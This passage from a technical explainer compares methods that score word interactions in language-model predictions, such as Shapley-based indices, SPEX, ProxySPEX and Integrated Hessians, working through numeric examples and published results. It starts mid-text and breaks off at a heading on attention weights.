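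For longer texts, it also matters which contexts get the most weight. The table shows the share of total weight each index gives to contexts of three sizes in a 15-token text.

| Other tokens present | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 13 | 7.1% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| 6 of 13 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| 13 of 13 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Shapley-Taylor depends most on nearly empty texts, which are the inputs least like a language model's training data. That seems a good reason to prefer one of the other indices for language, unless the effects of isolated words are of interest. But all of these indices give little weight to the full text the user gave the model, so a pair can score high because it interacts in fragments, even if it doesn't interact in the complete sentence.

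Another option is to average over all contexts with equal weight. Grabisch and Roubens derived this average as the Banzhaf interaction index, and Tsai and colleagues show that it also gives the pair scores of the best fit when every masked text counts equally. For a text of 15 tokens, the average depends almost entirely on texts with about half their tokens masked, because most of the possible masked texts are of this kind.

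### Film reviews scored with the three indices

Tsai and colleagues compared the indices on a BERT model that classified film reviews from their first two sentences with 82 percent accuracy. The value function was the model's probability that the review was positive after they deleted the words outside the set S. One review contained a double negative like the invented example: "I have Never forgot this movie." Faith-Shap gave "never" a score of −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, but it gave the pair 0.818. Shapley-Taylor gave the pair 1.077, and the Shapley interaction index gave it 1.166. Scores can exceed 1 even though the output is a probability, because a second difference combines four outputs and can be as large as 2.

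The model assigned a probability of 0.994 to the positive label for another review, "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away". These are the four largest pair scores from each index by absolute value.

| Rank | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blown, away: 0.293 | blown, away: 0.345 | blown, away: 0.318 |
| 2 | remember, blown: −0.158 | the, first: 0.191 | was, remember: 0.237 |
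| 3 | time, away: −0.127 | time, first: 0.182 | remember, blown: −0.180 |
| 4 | completely, away: −0.101 | watching, for: −0.169 | time, Satya: −0.167 |

All three indices rank the pair "blown" and "away" first, which makes sense for an idiom that needs both words. The rest of their rankings have little in common. "Remember" and "blown" rank second in Faith-Shap, third in the Shapley interaction index and fourteenth in Shapley-Taylor.

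These differences can't all be attributed to the axioms, because the estimation methods differed too. For Faith-Shap, the researchers fitted a regression to 4,000 masked texts with a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero. For the other two indices, they sampled random orders of the words. Even the Faith-Shap score for "blown" and "away" is 0.283 in one of the paper's tables and 0.293 in another. The 14-word review has only 16,384 masked versions, few enough to run the model on all of them, and an exact calculation would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the indices themselves. The example supports the top-ranked pair but gives little reason to trust the pairs below it.

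Tsai and colleagues also argue that only Faith-Shap finds meaningful single words in these reviews. Shapley-Taylor's single-word scores compare a one-word review with an empty one, and BERT's output for the review "remember" seems to have little to do with its output for the whole text. The objection seems fair, but the evidence is a handful of reviews that the researchers chose as interesting.

### Archipelago

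Archipelago, a method by Tsang and colleagues, averages a pair's squared second differences over two contexts, one with all the other tokens masked and one with all of them present. "Never" and "fails" score (16 + 100)/2 = 58, and "never" and "impress" score 10. With three words, each pair has only these two contexts, so Archipelago covers them all. With 20 words, it tests all 190 pairs with 422 runs of the model, whereas an exact Shapley interaction index needs more than a million.

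Archipelago would give each pair in the majority vote a score of 1, detecting the interactions that the Shapley interaction index misses. Because one of its two contexts is the complete text, it also gives far more weight than the index does to what the user wrote. But if two words interact only when a third word is present and a fourth is masked, both of its second differences are 0.

After Archipelago finds an interaction, it scores the group of words by the group's whole effect. Tsai and colleagues point out that this score breaks the dummy condition and satisfies efficiency only for certain functions. Both problems appear in the running example. A group of "never" and a word that has no effect would score −1, entirely because of "never". If the explanation divides the sentence into "never fails" and "impress", the groups score 1 and 3, which add up to 4 instead of 3 because the two groups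 interact.

### Scores with a direction

Every pair score described so far is symmetric, which some researchers consider a limitation. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023) argues that symmetric scores miss unequal influence between words, and it represents explanations as directed graphs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) defines an asymmetric interaction between two sets of words "in the presence of" one of them. Such wording could mean either the effect of one token when another is present or non-additivity, which is how much the other token's presence changes that effect.

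A score that measures non-additivity must give 0 for every pair of tokens in the earlier model that only adds fixed weights (1 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress"). If a score gives any pair a nonzero value there, it measures something else.

Bivariate Shapley, the score that Masoomi and colleagues applied to the review with "worst" and "surprisingly", doesn't pass this test. It uses the formula for the Shapley value of token i but keeps only the contexts that contain token j:

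$$E_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},\; j \in S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In the running example, "never" has an effect of 3 when only "fails" is present and 5 when "impress" is also present. The weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so the score of "never" given "fails" is about 2.17. The score of "fails" given "never" is 2. In the adding model, the corresponding scores are 0.5 and 0.25, half of each word's fixed weight, because "fails" comes before "never" in half of all orders. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) reports the same result for the function x₁ + x₁x₂². Half of the separate effect of x₁ is included in a pair score, and would be even if the interaction were zero.

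Bivariate Shapley therefore measures one token's effect given another, which is still useful for finding redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues draw an arrow from one word to another if the second word keeps its influence when the first is present. Words with many incoming arrows and no outgoing ones are the most influential, because they cancel the influence of the others and keep their own. For less clear cases, the paper suggests ranking the words with PageRank, an algorithm search engines have used to rank web pages by their links.

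But a missing arrow can mean that the word lost its influence, that it never had any, or that its positive and negative effects cancelled in the average. Comparing the score with the rest of the Shapley value helps. The Shapley value of "never" is 1, of which 2.17 comes from orders in which "fails" is already present and −1.17 from orders in which it isn't. The gap between these two parts indicates an interaction. In the adding model, both parts are 0.5.

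According to Baniecki and colleagues, the asymmetric interaction score of Lu and colleagues averages second differences and splits the result between the two directions. Unlike Bivariate Shapley, it would therefore measure non-additivity and be 0 for the adding model. For x₁ + x₁x₂², each direction gets half of the interaction. Since a second difference doesn't change when the two tokens swap places, any asymmetry in longer texts must come from how the method weights or divides the second differences. Such an asymmetry is much harder to interpret than one in Bivariate Shapley.

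### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues propose a more general approach, which they call meta-attribution. It starts with any method that gives scores to single tokens and asks how the score of one token depends on the presence of the others. The target token i always stays in the text. The other tokens come and go, and the quantity to explain is the score of i instead of the model's output. The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this new problem:

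$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\bigr]$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub>(S) is the score of token i when only the tokens in S are in the text. Suppose the single-token method is the Shapley value. "Never" scores −1 alone, 1 with only "fails", −3 with only "impress", and 1 in the full text. Adding "fails" raises the score of "never" by 2 if "impress" is masked and by 4 if it is present, so the meta-attribution from "fails" to "never" is 3. The meta-attribution from "impress" to "never" is −1. These two values and the −1 that "never" scores alone add up to 1, its score in the highlight. The method splits each score in a highlight into the token's own effect and the contributions of the other tokens.

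The meta-attribution from "never" to "fails" is also 3. The two directions match because, as Baniecki and colleagues note, the version based on Shapley values is symmetric by design. They also prove that the two directions always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score, which is 6 here. This version measures non-additivity, but its direction adds no information.

| Score | From "fails" to "never" | From "never" to "fails" | Same scores in the adding model |
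|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Shapley | 2.17 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 |

The two directions can have different values when the single-token scores come from another method. For x₁ + x₁x₂² with both inputs equal to 1, the interaction term x₁x₂² equals 1. Meta-attributions of integrated gradients, which accumulate the model's sensitivity to each input between a masked and an unmasked state, give 1/3 from x₂ to x₁ and 2/3 from x₁ to x₂. If the scores are gradients multiplied by inputs, the values are 1 and 2, respectively. The directional values therefore depend on how the method divides credit as well as on the model. Gradient-based versions still give 0 for a model that only adds separate effects, because each input's score then doesn't depend on the other inputs.

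In a demonstration, the researchers trained a transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract whole numbers from −9 to 9. They computed meta-attributions of AttnLRP, a method that passes scores backwards through a transformer, including its attention layers. In an example with a minus sign followed by −5, the score from the sign to the number was +5.38, and from the number to the sign it was −1.95. A symmetric index would give one number for this pair. The two directed scores help explain why AttnLRP gave the sign and the number opposite scores, but they don't mean that the pair pushes the model's answer in two directions.

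Baniecki and colleagues also applied the method to prompts for Gemma 3, Google's instruction-following language model. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, the pair "honey" and "butter" stood out, as did "is" and "vegan". In a radiology prompt, the presence of "embolism" increased the score of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have increased the score of "embolism". These results are plausible, and they show that directed scores can be computed for a 2025 model that writes whole answers. The researchers describe this part as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would also need tests of faithfulness.

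## Finding interactions in long inputs

Exact interaction scores require running the model on every masked version of a text, which is impossible for long inputs. The number of pairs and triples grows more slowly than the number of masked versions, but it soon becomes a problem too.

| Tokens | Masked versions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 |
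| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

At a million runs per second, the 100-token text would take about 40 quadrillion years. Archipelago tests each pair in only two contexts, but still needs 10,102 runs for 100 tokens and about a million for 1,000. Methods for longer texts therefore estimate the scores from a sample of masked texts, and those that handle the longest texts also assume that only a few interactions matter.

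### Estimating scores from random masks

The simplest estimator draws random contexts for a pair and averages the second differences. Each second difference takes four runs and gives information about only one pair. SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses every run for every pair. It computes a pair's interaction score as a weighted sum of all the outputs. The weight is positive if the text keeps both tokens or neither, and negative if it keeps exactly one. A thousand runs therefore give a thousand data points for each of the 4,950 pairs in a 100-token text.

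The resulting estimates are noisy. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance of these estimates can grow with the square of the model's output. It can also grow in proportion to the number of tokens for pairs, and to the square of that number for triples. Suppose a model outputs 1 for every masked version of a 100-token text. No tokens interact, so every pair score should be 0, but the positive and negative contributions to each estimate cancel only on average. With 10,000 random masks, drawn so that every number of kept tokens is equally likely, a typical pair score would be off by about 0.15.

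Two methods from 2024 are meant to reduce this noise. SVARM-IQ sorts the masked texts into groups and averages within each group. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a weighted regression, much like Faith-Shap. The regression is more accurate, but it has a coefficient for every pair or triple, and Thies and colleagues consider it impractical to run the model enough times to fit them all.

Published comparisons of these estimators have mostly stopped at about 20 features (tokens, sentences or other masked parts of the input), partly because measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores, which take a million model runs at that size. The algorithms themselves can handle somewhat more features. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, regressions with pair scores ran on inputs of up to 63 features, those with triples on up to 31, and those with groups of four on up to 15.

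### SPEX

The same researchers' own method, SPEX (2025), doesn't list every possible interaction. It looks for a short list K of token sets whose Fourier terms come close to reproducing all the outputs:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T \in K} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} \hat F(T)$$

This formula is a surrogate, a simple function fitted to approximate the model's outputs on masked versions of one input. The method assumes that most Fourier coefficients are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets of tokens (low degree). Finding those sets is the hard part because a 100-token text has about 79 million sets of up to five tokens.

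SPEX starts with structured masks. In the running example, suppose a researcher always keeps or masks "never" and "impress" together. This leaves four texts: one with none of the three words, one with "never" and "impress", one with "fails", and one with all three. Their outputs are 0, −2, −2 and 3. A Fourier transform of these four numbers gives four values, each the sum of two of the original eight coefficients.

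| Value | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | none: 0 | never, impress: −0.25 |
| −0.75 | never: −0.25 | impress: −0.5 |
| −0.75 | fails: 0 | never, fails, impress: −0.75 |
| 1.75 | never, fails: 1.75 | fails, impress: 0 |

This merging of coefficients is called aliasing. If only a few coefficients are large, most of the sums will contain at most one of them. Here the 1.75 comes entirely from "never" and "fails", but the researcher can't tell yet, because "fails" and "impress" could also have produced it.

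To find out, the researcher repeats the four runs with "never" masked where it was kept and kept where it was masked. This shift flips the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "never". The outputs are now −1, 3, 1 and −2, and the last sum becomes −1.75, so the large coefficient must belong to "never" and "fails". The second sum changes from −0.75 to −0.25. Flipping the sign of a single coefficient would not change its size, so this sum must mix several coefficients.

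With three words this saves nothing, because the two rounds use all eight texts. For long inputs, SPEX in effect uses eight switches, each connected to a random half of the tokens. Flipping a switch masks the connected tokens that were unmasked and unmasks the rest. The 256 possible settings of the switches give 256 masks and 256 sums. SPEX does this with three independent random sets of connections, because two large coefficients that share a sum in one set will probably be in different sums in another.

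SPEX reverses selected groups of tokens, because reversing them one at a time would take 100 rounds for 100 tokens. If a sum changes sign, the set behind it contains an odd number of tokens from the group. With 40 groups, the pattern of sign changes is enough to identify any set of up to five tokens. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Error correction is necessary because smaller coefficients in the same sum can produce wrong signs. With the settings in the experiments, the basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore allows three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. SPEX also tries changing the least certain signs, which sometimes recovers sets beyond this limit.

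Once SPEX identifies a set, it estimates the set's coefficient and subtracts that coefficient from every sum that includes it. A sum that mixed two large coefficients may then contain only one, so SPEX can decode another set. It repeats this procedure, called message passing, until it finds no new sets.

For 100 tokens, multiplying the three wirings by 256 settings and 41 rounds (40 with a shift and one without) gives 31,488 runs. For 1,000 tokens, the total is 43,008. Butler and colleagues give a lower figure of about 20,000 for 100 tokens. Using fewer switches reduces the number of runs but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

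### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues presented a cheaper successor, ProxySPEX, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Mask random sets of tokens and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. A decision tree predicts an output through a series of questions about whether particular tokens are present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
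3. Calculate the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees. At each question, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients without the token in question, and half the difference gives those with it.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients, and re-estimate them with a regression if this improves predictions on held-out data.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full list on film reviews and captioned images.

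Trees can find interactions without testing every set of tokens because they grow one question at a time. The fitting procedure chooses the question that reduces the error most, then repeats this within each branch. This works well when the tokens in an important interaction also matter separately or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy and measure it with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they take every subset formed by removing one token from its set and compute the share whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares.

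When SPEX was run on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning until the surrogates were accurate, the rate was consistently above 80 percent. This supports the assumption, but the models were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which compares images with captions, and neither generates text. The measure is also lenient with single tokens, because their only subset with one token removed is the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and so is often large. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew.

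A tree could miss the interaction in the invented double negative. When "impress" is present, the output is 3 if the text has both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −2 if it has just one. Splitting on either "never" or "fails" alone doesn't help, because the average output is 0.5 whether or not that word is present. The tree improves only after splitting on both, and in a text with hundreds of words it would find the right pair only by luck. In this example, the direct subset rate for the three largest coefficients is only 11 percent.

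Idioms are much less of a problem. If "green" and "hand" have an effect only when both are present, the Fourier coefficients of the pair, of each word and of the empty set all have the same size, so the hierarchy holds automatically. The trees are most likely to miss reversals, in which having both words has a similar effect to having neither. In real reviews, "fails" probably has some negative effect of its own, which would help the trees. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulation with ten random sets of five features and no smaller terms, where the trees did poorly. SPEX decodes each set directly, whether or not its subsets matter.

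### How well the surrogates predict the outputs

Both papers test how well a surrogate predicts outputs for random masks that weren't used to fit it. They measure this with R², the share of the variation in outputs that the surrogate explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average output, and negative for worse predictions.

Kang and colleagues explained DistilBERT's sentiment predictions on 160 film reviews by masking words. They also explained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small generative model, on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. They masked sentences in HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and words in DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or addition over a paragraph.

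The table compares the average R² of SPEX with that of the better of two methods that score features separately, LIME and Banzhaf values. LIME fits an additive formula mostly to lightly masked texts, while a Banzhaf value averages a feature's effect over all contexts with equal weight. The last column shows the best interaction index that the researchers could run.

| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Separate scores | Interaction index |
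|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

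SPEX is clearly better than separate scores in most rows, though the gap is small for some of the longer inputs. On short inputs, it does about as well as methods that consider every pair or triple, and on HotpotQA with 16 to 31 sentences it does slightly worse. Its main advantage is that it still runs on inputs too long for those methods. The surrogates for the longest reviews had 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words. Shapley values had an R² of −17 on these reviews, but they are designed to divide up the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for half-masked text.

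Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. They report that it reproduced outputs about 15 to 25 percent more faithfully than LASSO, a regression that scores features separately and sets many scores to zero. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Computing time fell less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The paper lists the question-answering models as Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the appendix, so their size is unclear.

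The number of runs in these tests was between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features and 9,000 to 37,000 for a 512-word review. ProxySPEX needs much less computation than SPEX, but explaining a large model's answer to a long prompt still takes a lot.

### Removing features and recovering marked sentences

Both papers also use the surrogate to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then mask them and measure the actual change. When r is small, this tests the explanation on inputs closer to the original text. For inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX was competitive with pairwise methods on sentiment and better than all of them on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it beat methods that score features separately. Butler and colleagues found that removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed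 the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by LASSO. With the same number of runs, SPEX beat LASSO only on sentiment.

HotpotQA includes human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the average share of their sentences that people had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf (the version of Faith-Shap that weights all masted texts equally) at every number of runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But the score doesn't penalize omissions, so a pair of marked sentences gets a perfect score even if the question needs a third. The sentences a person would need may also differ from those the model uses, since it might answer from memory or from a clue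 elsewhere.

### A trolley problem for GPT-4o mini

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it can explain models whose internals are private. Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people tied to the track. The model had to judge the statement that you should not pull the lever as true or false. The correct answer is true, but the model chose false 92.1 percent of the time.

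The Shapley values attribute most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible because the four words together strongly suggest the familiar version, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by describing the same situation with a different vehicle and mechanism.

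They did run such a check on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. The model's surrogate gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain because you haven't stretched. These scores are surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, as the surrogate predicted. But the prediction came largely from single-word terms, so its success is better evidence for the surrogate than for the interactions in it.

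### What R² on random masks leaves open

If each token has a 50% chance of being masked, versions of a 100-token text that keep 90 or more tokens practically never occur. A surrogate can therefore have a high R² and still be wrong about the original text and small edits to it, which are what users usually care about.

A high R² can come mostly from separate word scores, so the importance of interactions is better measured by the improvement over a good additive model. On the longest film reviews, separate word scores already explain 59 percent of the variation, and SPEX raises this to 71 percent.

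Over uniformly random masks, the variation the surrogate leaves unexplained equals the sum of the squared errors in its Fourier coefficients, excluding the constant term. An R² close to 1 therefore rules out any large missing interaction. But R² is around 0.5 on DROP, and the unexplained half could consist of thousands of tiny effects or of one interaction larger than any on the list. The surrogate can also fail on individual texts even when the average R² over many examples is high.

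### Estimators published in 2026

Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP keeps the boosted trees but calculates Shapley and other interaction scores from them directly. This takes time proportional to the size of the trees, while the Fourier calculation in ProxySPEX can become exponentially slower as trees get deeper. ProxySHAP can also correct for the surrogate's mistakes by applying the SHAP-IQ estimator to the difference between the model and the surrogate, then adding the result to the surrogate's scores. These differences are usually smaller than the model's outputs, so the estimates are less noisy.

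With many features, the correction can still add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n for pairs and n² for triples. Across 54 datasets, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. They also report results for more than 1,000 features, but they computed exact scores by brute force only up to 25 features, and their film-review test explained DistilBERT with 14. For larger tables of data they used tree models, whose exact scores are easy to calculate. They acknowledge that a surrogate made of trees may have an advantage on these models.

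*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses a surrogate to estimate Shapley values. It selects interactions with ProxySPEX, then fits a regression using only the Fourier terms for sets with an odd number of tokens, because the Shapley value depends only on those terms. In the example, the Shapley value of "never" is −2 × (−0.25 − 0.75/3) = 1, calculated from the coefficients for the single word (−0.25) and for all three words (−0.75). The coefficient for "never" and "fails" is 1.75, by far the largest in the example, but it doesn't affect the highlight because the pair has an even number of words.

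*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) builds its surrogate from a tensor network, which represents a huge table of numbers as many small, connected tables. It can compute a pair's Shapley interaction score by keeping every other token with probability t and averaging the expected second difference over all t from 0 to 1. For "never" and "fails", this expected difference is 4 + 6t, which averages to 7, the same score as before.

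Some tasks may not need interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic problems, treating heads as the features to remove. A method without interactions performed about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched 96. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProxySPEX, which used 5,000 runs in similar experiments by Butler and colleagues.

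The current limit on input length depends on how success is defined. SPEX can produce a surrogate for inputs of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but its R² at that length was measured on DistilBERT. In the longest tests on generative models, with inputs of about 1,000 words, surrogates explain roughly half of the variation. At that length, a single explanation at the full SPEX setting takes about 40,000 model runs.

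## Scores taken from gradients and attention

Researchers who have access to a model's weights can use its gradients and attention weights instead of running it on thousands of masked texts. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of the output to every input, and the model computes its attention weights anyway. Both therefore take little compute, but neither is a second difference.

### Integrated Gradients

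A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the numbers in a token's embedding, the list that represents it, changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradients while the whole text fades in along a straight line from an uninformative baseline x′, such as embeddings of zeros, to the actual input x:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

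The method follows a path because the gradient at the input can be close to zero when the output has levelled off there. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) explains that a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

The invented sentiment model gives outputs only for words that are fully present or fully masked. To fill in the values between, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ run from 0 to 1 as "never", "fails" and "impress" fade in, and multiply the Möbius coefficients by them:

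$$f = -x_1 - 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_1x_2 - 4x_1x_3 - 3x_2x_3 + 6x_1x_2x_3$$

When all three words are at level t, the gradient for "never" is −1 + 6t². It rises from −1 at t = 0 to 5 at t = 1 and averages 1, which is also the Shapley value of "never". The scores for the other two words match their Shapley values too. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, so averaged gradients and Shapley values usually differ.

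### Integrated Hessians

An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so it has gradients of its own. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply the method a second time, to its own scores, in order to find out how much token j contributed to the score of token i. For two different tokens the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, H_{ij}(\alpha\beta)\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

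Here H<sub>ij</sub>(u) is the second derivative of the output for tokens i and j, taken a fraction u of the way along the path from the baseline to the input. It measures how fast the gradient for one token changes as the other fades in. The Hessian is the table of all these second derivatives. For "never" and "fails", the second derivative is 4 + 6x₃, which is 4 without "impress" and 10 with it, matching the second differences. The integral over α comes from the original score, and the integral over β comes from explaining that score. The factor β appears because token i has only partly faded in at that point of the path, and the factor α comes from the chain rule.

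In the example, αβ averages 1/4 and its square averages 1/9, so the pair scores 4/4 + 6/9, or about 1.67.

| | Integrated Hessians | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 1.67 | 7 |
| never, impress | −0.33 | −1 |
| fails, impress | −0.08 | 0 |

Each token also has a score with itself, here −0.33 for "never", −1.08 for "fails" and 1.92 for "impress". These scores and the pair scores, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to the output of 3, apart from rounding. Janizek and colleagues call this property interaction completeness. For the model that only adds fixed weights, every pair scores 0, as it should.

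A token's score with itself can include part of its interactions with other tokens, although Janizek and colleagues interpret it as the token's main effect after subtracting those interactions. Suppose "green" and "hand" raise an output by 1 only when both are present, so f = x₁x₂. Their method gives the pair 0.25 in each order and each word 0.25 with itself. Half of the effect is therefore assigned to single words, even though neither word has any effect alone. Shapley-Taylor would assign all of it to the pair.

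Integrating over a path also helps with saturation. Janizek and colleagues trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as with both off. The Hessian at the input also misses the interaction, because the output is flat there, so all second derivatives are 0. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction because the path crosses the region where the two effects cancel.

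For text, the method was applied to DistilBERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, and to a simpler convolutional network trained from scratch. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The scores suggest why the two models disagreed, though this is only one sentence.

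The evidence on accuracy comes from simulated data with known interactions. Janizek and colleagues removed the pairs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how fast its error grew. They report that Integrated Hessians beat all the other methods on five kinds of interaction, although they make an exception for a sampled Shapley interaction index in the caption to their plot. That index is much slower, and they estimated that it would need 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. Integrated Hessians usually needs fewer than 300 points on the path, and often around 50.

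### Networks made of straight pieces

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat below zero and a straight line above it. A network built from such pieces has second derivatives of 0 everywhere except at the bends, where they don't exist, so any method based on the Hessian will find no interactions.

A single unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 1. The unit is flat until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 and straight afterwards, so its second derivatives are zero on both sides of the bend. The whole interaction comes from the bend, which a grid of points on the path will miss.

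Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU, after training, with a smooth approximation:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

This β sets how sharp the bend is and is unrelated to the β in the integral. With β = 10, the unit's output at the bend is 0.07 instead of 0, and the pair gets a score of about 0.17 in each order. A larger β makes the smoothed network closer to the original but confines the curvature to a narrower stretch of the path. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed grows at most with the square of β, so doubling β could require four times as many.

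The problem is less serious for language models than for many other networks. BERT and DistilBERT use a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU, and the calculation of attention weights is smooth as well.

### Words that are half present

The straight path has another problem in text, because a point halfway between a baseline and the embedding of "fails" is not the embedding of any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that such points don't represent text, which casts doubt on gradients computed there. Their method bends the path to keep it close to real words. It produces single-token scores, but Integrated Hessians also uses the straight path and so has the same problem. Janizek and colleagues offer a version that averages over several baselines drawn from the training data, so that the result depends less on one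 arbitrary starting point.

A straight path also fades in all the words at the same rate, so it never includes a text with one word fully present and another absent. Suppose a unit computes max(0, g − n − 0.5), where g stands for "good" and n for "not". "Good" alone gives 0.5, and every other combination gives 0. The second difference is −0.5, which masking would find easily. But g and n are always equal on the path, so the unit stays at 0, and both Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians give scores of 0. Smoothing with β = 10 changes the pair's score only to about −0.02.

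It is hard to tell how often this happens in real models. Jumelet and Zuidema tested Integrated Hessians and other interaction methods on artificial languages. They found that the methods' performance varied a great deal, and that success on these small tasks may not carry over to natural language.

### Integrated Directional Gradients

In 2021, Sikdar and colleagues proposed Integrated Directional Gradients, a method for scoring whole groups of words. It measures how the output responds when all the words in a group move together, again along a path from a baseline. Sun lists it alongside Integrated Hessians as a way to estimate interactions, but the two methods measure different things. The slope in a combined direction is always the sum of the slopes in the separate directions. So before any rescaling, "never fails" would score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in both the running example and the adding model.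 The method works with ReLU because it needs only first derivatives, but this also means that its score before rescaling can't show whether two words interact.

The candidate groups come from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller phrases. This keeps the search short, because a 20-word sentence has about a million possible groups, but a tree that splits every phrase in two has only 19 phrases of more than one word. The phrases also make sense to readers. But they consist of neighbouring words, so "women" in a premise and "men" in a hypothesis can't form a group. Jumelet and Zuidema point out the same restriction in interaction methods based on contextual decomposition, an older technique that traces a phrase's contribution through a network.

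### Attention weights as pair scores

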